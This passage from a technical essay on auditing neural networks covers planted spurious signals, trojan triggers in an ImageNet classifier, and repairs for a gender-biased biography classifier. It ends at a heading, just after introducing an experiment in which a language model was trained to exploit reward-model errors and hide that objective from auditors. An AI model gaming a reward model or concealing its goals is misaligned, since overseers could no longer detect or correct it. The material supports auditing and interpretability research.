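Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in ImageNet, but nobody knows how many they missed. A detection rate is the share of a network's proxies that inspectors find, and researchers can't calculate it for an ordinary network because they don't know how many proxies it has. They can calculate it if they plant the flaws themselves. If they plant twelve flaws and inspectors find five, the detection rate is 5/12, at least for flaws of that kind. If they also show the inspectors networks without the flaws, they can measure how often a tool raises a false alarm.

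### The auditing game

Olah's team at OpenAI used planted flaws in its auditing game. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives an example in which one researcher alters a network so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher gets only the altered network and must use inspection tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at the network's errors. An inspector who checked one feature at a time could easily miss this flaw, since a dog or a cat alone wouldn't trigger it.

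Olah hoped that auditors who could find a flaw chosen by a colleague could also find problems that arise in training. The post gives no results, and in a later comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan wrote that it would be good to know how successful the auditors were. Other groups have since run similar tests on image classifiers, and researchers have also played the game with a language model.

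### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a forerunner of these tests, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in 2018. It was one of several papers to find that some saliency methods produce much the same map whatever the weights in a network's higher layers are, so the map can't reveal what those layers learned.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether inspection tools reveal a proxy. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the X-rays. She doesn't know about the tag and must decide whether the network is fit for use.

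The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of a single class and then trained networks in the usual way. The signal was a small tag (reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays), a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a network had come to rely on the signal, they measured its "spurious score":

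$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big].$$

Here *x* is an image without the signal, *x* + *c* is the same image with the signal added, *f* gives the network's predicted class, and *j* is the class that carried the signal in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the signal moves 90% of the other images into class *j*. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

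They then tested four kinds of saliency map. The simplest shows the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. They used a standard measure of visual similarity on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For images with the tag, the average similarities were:

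| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
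| Dog breeds | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network ignores it as when the network relies on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity in every row, including the rows where a high value is a false alarm. This fits the earlier sanity checks, since guided backpropagation is one of the methods whose maps depend little on the higher layers.

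The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even when the network relied on the blur and the image contained it, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

The researchers also simulated an inspector who has only images without the signal. They compared the maps that spurious and normal networks produced for the same images, reasoning that an inspector would notice nothing wrong if the maps were alike. For networks trained with the tag, guided backpropagation gave similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, so its maps would probably have raised no concern. The other three methods gave 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, but they conclude that these methods fail too. The difference between the maps might be no larger than it would be for two normal networks trained from different starting points, and it could not have revealed a tag that was not in the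 images.

### Concepts and influential training images

The study also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which combines a linear probe with a gradient. The inspector collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a probe to recognise the concept from the network's activations. TCAV then measures how much the score for a class changes when the activations move in the direction the probe found. Unlike a probe alone, TCAV gives evidence that the network uses the concept.

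When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the network's reliance on them and was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. It struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. For bone age, they also tried six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. A statistical test on these concepts alone found no difference between the spurious and normal networks, so an inspector who didn't think to test for a tag would have had no warning.

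A related method, ACE, is meant to avoid this problem by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. In the researchers' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a particular test image. When the test image had a tag and the network relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. But the inspector had to choose a tagged test image to see this. One common measure of the method's quality is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's own class, and this share rose for the spurious networks. An inspector who relied on this measure could have become more confident in a flawed network.

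*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) suggests a way to find a proxy in training images without already suspecting it. The researchers put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, couldn't show the square for one of these errors because the test photograph didn't contain it. The researchers instead identified the training photograph that most influenced the error, then found that the influential pixels in it were those of the red square.

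An inspector could follow these steps without already suspecting red squares, but would need the training data and an error to start from. The square is also about as conspicuous as a planted signal can be, so the example doesn't show how well the method would work on a blurred background.

### Confirming a suspected proxy and finding an unsuspected one

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools they tested can help confirm that a model relies on a visible signal the inspector already suspects, but do not reliably find one that nobody suspects. An inspector who suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, examine the class it predicts, and test for "tag" as a concept, but an inspector who doesn't suspect it has no reason to do any of these.

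*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is an example of confirmation. The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported spurious features. For each class, they took an image containing the spurious feature and traced which internal features contributed to the prediction. They found the spurious feature in all seven classes, including graffiti for "freight car", and ablating these features reduced the network's reliance on them with little loss of accuracy. The result is useful for repairing networks, but it doesn't measure how often the method would find unknown proxies, because the researchers knew which classes and images to examine.

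Inspectors have nevertheless found proxies they didn't suspect, such as the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, which was visible in the maps of ordinary examples. Finding such a proxy is harder when none of the inspector's images contain it. The training data often includes images that do, but a developer who gets a network from someone else may not have any.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about the possible spurious signals and others did not. The median ratings were:

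| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious network in only one condition, when they knew about the signals and saw TCAV results. Among those who didn't know about the signals, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3. The researchers don't count 3, the middle of the scale, as a rejection. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating of the spurious network without lowering that of the normal one, so they may have given participants some useful warning. The influential training images lowered both ratings, which suggests general doubt rather than recognition of the flaw.

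### Twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier

A tool that explains a network's response to existing images can't reveal a trigger that none of those images contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore focused on tools that create their own images. They planted twelve "trojans" in an ImageNet classifier, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong label when a particular trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles, so a picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin was labeled "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada".

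To plant the trojans, the researchers gave a trained network two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered examples. For each patch or style, they altered and relabelled one image in 3,000. For each object, they relabelled about one photograph in 1,500, choosing ones that already contained it. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the change would have been hard to notice from an ordinary test score.

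Half of the patches and styles worked only on images of one class, much like the combination of dog and cat in the auditing game. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a "goose" but did not affect how it classified other animals. To teach the network this distinction, the researchers also added strawberries to images of other classes without changing their labels.

They first tested 16 saliency methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location and compared it with a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the image and uses no information about the network. Fifteen of the 16 methods did not consistently beat the edge detector.

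The main test compared nine methods of feature synthesis. These methods start with a class, such as "cicada", and search for an image or patch that leads the network to choose it. If the result looks like a fork, an inspector can guess the trigger. Seven of the methods came from earlier work:

- Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two of these synthesised images for the class's output, and two for internal units that contributed to it.
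- One created adversarial patches by altering pixels directly.
- TABOR was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers.
- "Robust feature-level adversaries" altered the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, which tends to produce more recognisable objects.

The researchers added two methods based on the last of these. One retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that produce activations similar to those of the synthetic patches. These images show real objects, which are usually easier for the inspector to name.

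For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. The two methods that used an image generator and SNAFUE did best, but none exceeded 50% overall, and the best score was 49%. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share who did recognise it was

$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125} \approx 42\%.$$

TABOR and one pair of feature-visualisation methods failed. Synthesising images for the class's output worked better than synthesising them for internal units, which suggests it is hard to infer a network's overall behaviour from a few of its parts. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together. No method generally worked for styles.

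The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The human judges were more accurate and more consistent, which makes it harder to run such tests cheaply.

The figure of 42% is probably optimistic for a real audit. The tools were given the class that each trojan affected, while an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have to check 1,000 classes. Participants also chose from a list that contained the correct trigger. The surveys covered only real trojans, so they don't measure how often people would wrongly report a trigger in a network that had none. But the participants were members of the public working from ten pictures, and an expert with access to the network could try many more approaches.

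### The follow-up competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report how experts did on two challenges using the same network. The first was to beat the 49% record with a new method, and an entry by Yun and colleagues did so by refining the retrained image generator. The second was to identify four more trojans with secret triggers. Entrants knew the affected classes but had no list of options, and they could use any method.

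The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams made 15 correct guesses out of 20, and two teams identified all four. This is much better than the survey result, even though the secret objects changed the label in only 18% to 40% of images, compared with at least 82% for the patches and styles.

Both teams that identified every trigger compared the altered network with a clean one. One team used a method called TextCAVs to measure how sensitive each network was to thousands of concepts, taken from words a language model had suggested. Concepts that affected the altered network but not the clean one were likely triggers. Olah's team was working on a similar idea, which they called "model diffing", in 2019.

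A developer looking for a natural proxy often has no clean network to compare with. Every network trained on the same photographs may rely on the same proxy, in which case comparing two of them would show no difference. Comparing networks is better suited to finding what a particular change did to a network, such as further training by an outside contractor.

Style trojans remained hard to find in the competition too. The blurred background in the study by Adebayo and colleagues was similarly hard to detect, even though the tools were very different. Both signals are spread over much of the picture. Natural proxies can also be spread out, as the signs of the hospital were in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. A tool's success with patches and objects may therefore be weak evidence that it can find such a proxy.

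### Whether people can read the features of newer networks

The networks in these tests were mostly of a type that developers have since largely replaced. Newer vision systems often use foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured whether people can tell what a feature in these models responds to, as an inspector would need to do. They did not plant flaws in the models.

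The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six networks and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Each participant saw a synthetic picture for a feature and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where it responded. In one task, the participant clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

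On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary network trained on labelled images scored 86, while the four foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less when describing the foundation models' features. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating but the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions.

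These results offer little support for Olah's hope that concepts would become clearer as networks improved up to human level. The foundation models classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than the ordinary networks, yet people found their features harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues suggest that the models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between ability and clarity in either direction. DINOv3, whose training encourages features to respond to small regions, was very capable and among the easier foundation models to interpret, so how hard a model is to interpret may depend more on its training method than on its ability.

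The study also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests. Earlier researchers had shown people example images for a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative examples with ones that revealed almost nothing, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could apparently eliminate the wrong answer without understanding the unit. The trojan surveys were also multiple choice, so elimination may have raised scores on them too.

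### Whether planted flaws are representative

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and label. Adebayo and colleagues kept only the spurious networks in which the signal changed the prediction more than 85% of the time. A natural proxy may have less influence and be used alongside the intended features, as with the purse's buckle in the study by Singla and colleagues.

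But a planted flaw may also be harder to find. Bird feeders appear in many hummingbird photographs, so an inspector may think of them or come across them by chance. An inspector is unlikely to think of testing whether a fork produces "cicada", because forks have no obvious connection with cicadas. Tools that look for the most typical features of a class can also miss such a trigger. One competition team reported that its method tended to show the stronger natural features of the class and obscure the trojan.

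How researchers plant the flaw also matters. Adebayo's team changed the training images and let the network learn the proxy through normal training, which is close to how natural proxies arise. Casper's team added the flaw to a network that had already learned the classes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer benchmark of 130 object detectors with 18 kinds of reliance. One bird detector, for example, responds fully only to birds on a beach. Each detector has one component that detects the object and another that checks for the required attribute. If the attribute is missing, the system reduces the first component's score.

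This gives precise control over how strongly the system relies on the proxy, but the reliance comes from an extra component that anyone examining the system's structure would see at once, rather than from a feature learned inside a single network. The benchmark is therefore better suited to methods that work from outputs, like the one it was used to test. In that method, a language model proposes a proxy, generates images with and without it, and revises the idea if the detector's scores don't match the prediction. Allowing these revisions improved the method's results. The method also found that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

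The main argument for planted flaws is that researchers know the right answer. When an inspector reports that a network with no planted flaw relies on some texture, the report may be plausible but wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that with a trojan, the organisers can tell whether an interpretation is causally correct. They describe the benchmark as a basic sanity check and accept that many real faults will not resemble trojans.

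That reply justifies using planted flaws to compare tools and to expose ones that don't work. Fifteen saliency methods failed to beat an edge detector consistently, even though they were given images containing the trigger and only had to locate it, so the result is informative even if natural proxies are different. It is much harder to justify using the 49% score as the detection rate for natural proxies, since nobody knows how much the two rates differ or which is higher.

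Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by testing the same tools on both planted flaws and confirmed natural proxies. But the confirmed proxies are probably easier to find than average, because people have already found them, so a tool that detects all of them could still miss most of the others.

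## A biography classifier that relied on gender

The image studies tested suspected proxies with pictures that showed the proxy without the intended feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set up a case where the training data contained no such examples. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset labelled by profession and gender. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that recognised only gender would have scored perfectly, both in training and on held-out biographies selected in the same way.

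Marks and colleagues call this the ambiguous set. They also made a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They used it to measure the results and to build some comparison classifiers, but not to inspect or repair the original one.

The classifier has two parts. Pythia-70M, a small language model already trained on general text, turns each biography into activations. A linear classifier then averages the activations from one of the later layers over the whole biography and computes a weighted sum of these averages. Only the weights in this sum were trained on the ambiguous set.

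### Finding the units that affect the answer

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active units from a large set, for several parts of every layer. Each autoencoder splits a list of activations **x** into

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here *f*ᵢ is how active unit *i* is, **v**ᵢ is the direction the unit represents, **b** is a constant, and **ε** is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the researchers kept **ε** in the calculation, splitting the activations this way did not change the classifier's answers.

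They then estimated how much each unit contributed to those answers. They measured the classifier's error on a biography as *m* = −log *C*(*y*|*x*), where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of a unit with activation *a* is the change in error when the unit is set to zero:

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x).$$

For example, if ablating a unit lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.9 to 0.6 for a nurse's biography, the error rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is 0.40.

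Running the model again for every unit would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. If a unit's activation is 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in activation, removing the activation should raise the error by about 0.6. One set of gradients gives this estimate for all units at once. The method is less accurate when the error doesn't change linearly with the activation, and it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the researchers used the gradients at ten points between the actual activation and zero.

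The researchers added up each unit's effects over a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the 67 units whose average exceeded a threshold. Unlike a linear probe, this method leaves out units that track gender without affecting the answer. People still had to judge which of the remaining units were proxies. The size of the effect could not show this, because units for gender and units for profession both reduce the error on the ambiguous set.

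### Judging and removing the units

For each unit, the researchers read the passages from The Pile, a large collection of general text, that activated it most strongly. They also looked at which words the language model became more or less likely to predict when they ablated the unit. Many units responded to gendered pronouns or names, while a few responded to nursing or academic work. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 units irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. This step required extra text but no more labels or biographies.

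Marks and colleagues then set the 55 units to zero whenever the model processed a biography. They call the procedure SHIFT, for "Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming".

As an optional last step, the researchers retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set, using the altered model's activations. The original weights were fitted to the intact activations, so they may not make the best use of what remains. Although gender predicts every label in this set, the retrained classifier can use gender only if information about it still reaches the final activations, and the ablation removes most of that information.

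### Accuracy before and after

The table gives results on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the answers match the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
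| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 units ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row shows a problem that the ambiguous set hid. Let *p* be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *q* the accuracy on the other two groups. Because the groups are the same size, profession accuracy is (*p* + *q*)/2 and gender accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2. For the original classifier, this gives *p* = 99.3% and *q* = 24.5%, so it was almost always right about the kinds of people in its training data and usually wrong about the other two groups. After SHIFT and retraining, *p* is 95.1% and *q* is 91.1%.

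Removing random units does not have this effect. When the researchers ablated 55 units at random, profession accuracy was 61.8%, almost the same as before. Choosing the units with the help of the balanced set gave 88.5%, no better than choosing them by human judgement. (The worst-group figure for that comparison, 62.9%, is puzzling, since the other two figures in its row imply at least 68% in every group if the groups are equal in size.)

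The neurons, which are the individual numbers in the activations, were much less useful. The researchers could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up judging them one by one. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, gender accuracy stayed at 73.2%, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped identify the profession.

Concept bottleneck probing is another way to exclude the proxy. The researchers list words related to the professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The classifier's only inputs are measures of how similar a biography's activations are to the activations for each word. This requires the researchers to describe the intended goal but not to identify the proxy.

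The experiment is the clearest example of inspection as a check separate from test scores, because the repaired classifier matches one trained on balanced data even though no example showed it that profession mattered and gender did not. SpuFix, the repair for ImageNet classifiers, also removes features that a person judged spurious. But ImageNet includes some hummingbirds without feeders, so its labels give some indication of which feature matters, while those in the ambiguous set give none. Marks and colleagues argue that the problem with unintended signals is that they are unintended, not that they predict the labels too poorly. They have in mind cases such as training on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the reward equally well.

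### What the repair depends on

The inspector has to recognise the proxy. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name it in advance, but the people who judged the 67 units had designed the training set so that gender would be the proxy. Unlike the auditing game, the experiment was not a blind test. Gender is also a familiar concept with obvious signs in English text. An inspector might have judged the units less accurately if the proxy had been a writing style common among nurses.

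The units also have to separate the proxy from the intended goal. If one unit responded to both "she" and "ward", ablating it would remove some of the evidence for nursing along with some of the proxy. Human raters gave the units that mattered in this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

Some of the proxy may not be in any unit. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT leaves that part in place, uninterpreted. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) suggests that this affects the results. It tested autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, which had units for some of what the general ones had left unexplained. With them, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on the biographies rose by 12.5% and its profession accuracy by 1.7%.

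The repair also requires the model to have learned something about the intended goal. Pythia-70M already represented nursing and academic work before the classifier was trained, so the classifier could use that information once the gender units were removed. A network trained from scratch on images of cows that always stand on grass might have no usable representation of a cow. Removing its grass detector would show that it had relied on grass, but would not enable it to recognize cows.

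### Deleting the pronouns instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. The post reports that 10 of the 55 ablated units came from the embedding, the first stage of the model, where activations represent individual words or parts of words. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from units that recognise words such as "she", without a more abstract representation of gender.

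In that case, the developer could remove the words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous set and training an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Like SHIFT, this method used no biographies of male nurses or female professors for training.

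The comparison is slightly unfair to SHIFT because the probe used an earlier layer of the model. On the layer Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. A developer with only the ambiguous set might not have known which layer would work better. But a similar probe on another model's embedding reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

Other work supports the view that professions are easy to recognise in these biographies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses the same collection to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to find patterns that hold across several sets of data. The researchers gave 25% of the training biographies a wrong label, because the vocabulary of each profession would otherwise have predicted the labels far better than gender did.

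The post concludes only that this dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. The original result still holds, since inspection did reveal the proxy and removing the units did repair the classifier. But a developer who read a few dozen of the training biographies would probably have noticed that all the nurses were women, and could then have repaired the classifier without looking inside the model.

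### Larger models and benchmarks

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. Both are much larger than Pythia-70M, though still small by 2026 standards. On the balanced set, the results were:

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
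|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

In the Gemma models, SHIFT with retraining again matched training on balanced data, so the main result is not limited to a tiny model. Retraining mattered much more than it did in Pythia-70M, where ablation alone brought most of the improvement. Ablation alone removed the Gemma models' reliance on gender but left profession accuracy below 80%.

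The advantage over simpler methods also shrank in larger models. SHIFT with retraining beat concept bottleneck probing by 9.8 percentage points in Pythia-70M, 4.1 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 in Gemma-2-9B, where SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower. In the largest model, listing some words related to the professions worked nearly as well on this task as inspecting the model's units. Yin and colleagues also report 95.0% for "linear probing" in Gemma-2-9B, but their probe uses the autoencoder's units, so the result doesn't show how a probe on the original activations would compare.

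CircuitLasso is a faster way to choose which units to examine. It fits a new linear classifier to the units in one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and a person then looks for gender among the units with the largest weights. For Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting units. With retraining, it reached 96.9%. But the weights describe the new classifier, not the one a developer already has, so CircuitLasso is better suited to building a repaired classifier than to checking an existing one.

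Researchers have also turned SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or selects the units that contribute most to a probe trained to predict gender. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version of this test, and both papers use Amazon product reviews as well as the biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the biographies to test combinations of several autoencoders. A high score shows that an autoencoder has separate units for gender and profession. But training a gender probe requires gender labels, so a score based on one can't show whether anyone would have found the proxy without already suspecting it.

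Separating the units is harder when the model should still recognise gender but not use it for a particular decision. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this case in Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. Ablating units chosen for their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, while the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing units by their correlation with the bias was more effective. An inspector who ranks units only by estimated effect, as SHIFT does, may therefore overlook some that matter.

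### Testing for shortcuts by rewriting the text

UNMASK, a system published by Ravuru and Srivastava in August 2026, looks for proxies in text classifiers without using their internals. A language model first reads training texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns that might be spurious. It writes each suggestion as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether it contains "never". The system keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

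These associations show only that a pattern could be a proxy. To find out whether a classifier uses it, UNMASK first looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. Suppose the pattern is *b*, its associated label is *k*, and the classifier's answer is *ŷ*. The system measures

$$P(\hat{y} = k \mid b(x) = 1,\; y \neq k)$$

and checks whether this is higher than the rate at which the classifier answers *k* for texts without the pattern. If it is, GPT-4o rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. UNMASK counts the pattern as a proxy if the rewriting reliably lowers the classifier's probability for *k*.

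Ravuru and Srivastava tested the system on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system found ten patterns in the training data and confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a newer classifier, used six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by about ten. In film reviews, the system found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but none of those it could test passed the rewriting test, which is correct because such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect.

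The confirmed patterns also helped repair a model. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, BERT's accuracy on the worst combination of label and demographic group was 59.0%. Retraining its last layer on data balanced with UNMASK's patterns raised this to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

UNMASK would probably have trouble with gender if it were applied unchanged to the ambiguous biographies. The first check requires texts in which the proxy and the label disagree, such as a professor's biography that contains "she", and the ambiguous set has hardly any. The system can also discard a pattern that appears in nearly every text of one class, on the assumption that the pattern helps define that class. "She" might well appear in nearly every biography of a female nurse.

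A developer who already suspects gender can skip those steps. They can take a nurse's biography, change "she" to "he", replace the first name, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes to "professor". The edited text describes a male nurse, a case missing from the training data, and the correct label is still "nurse". A developer with only the ambiguous set can therefore still test for the proxy, even though ordinary held-out scores would not reveal it.

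### What internals add when such tests are possible

Rewriting doesn't require access to the model's weights or a sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train for a large model. Where rewriting works, it also directly measures how the classifier's answers change. When people can easily name and edit a proxy, inspecting the model's internals adds little to the evidence that the classifier uses it.

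Internals are more useful for deciding what to test. SHIFT's list of 67 units was based on their effect on the classifier, whereas UNMASK's suggestions come from a language model that reads the texts and never examines the classifier. In the toxicity data, UNMASK recovered six of the eight demographic identities that people had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". An inspector might have found those two by looking for influential units, though nobody has run that comparison. They may also have been weaker proxies there than gender was in the biographies.

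Inspecting internals could also reveal proxies that are hard to express as text patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can't detect shortcuts such as topic or style, because it considers only patterns it can write as code. A sparse autoencoder may have a unit for an academic tone, even if no list of words defines that tone. The biography experiment gives little evidence on this point, because much of its proxy consisted of individual words.

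Each kind of test can also help catch errors in the other. Rewriting a text may change more than the intended pattern. In a manual check of 100 of UNMASK's edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Ablation may remove more than intended, or leave some of the proxy in the part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. If ablating a "female" unit and changing the pronouns both move the classifier from "nurse" towards "professor", the two results together are stronger evidence that it relies on gender than either alone.

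Inspecting internals would matter most where nobody can write an example in which the proxy and the intended concept disagree, or label it correctly. A developer can edit a female nurse's biography to describe a man, but can't easily produce an answer that looks good to every available evaluator and is known to be bad. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* therefore recommends trying SHIFT on harder targets, such as the models that score answers during training and may reward flattery instead of correctness. It also suggests testing whether SHIFT can distinguish models that behave identically in training but have different goals. The post reports promising results for similar methods on more complex datasets, but says that none were known to have separated concepts like these.

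## A language model trained to hide its objective

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for the intended goal of serving the user. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot can score well by exploiting them. Developers can't detect this from the training scores, because those come from the same reward model.

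Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of researchers deliberately trained a language model to pursue this kind of proxy and not to reveal it. Four other teams, who didn't know what the first group had done, then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

### How the model learned the proxy

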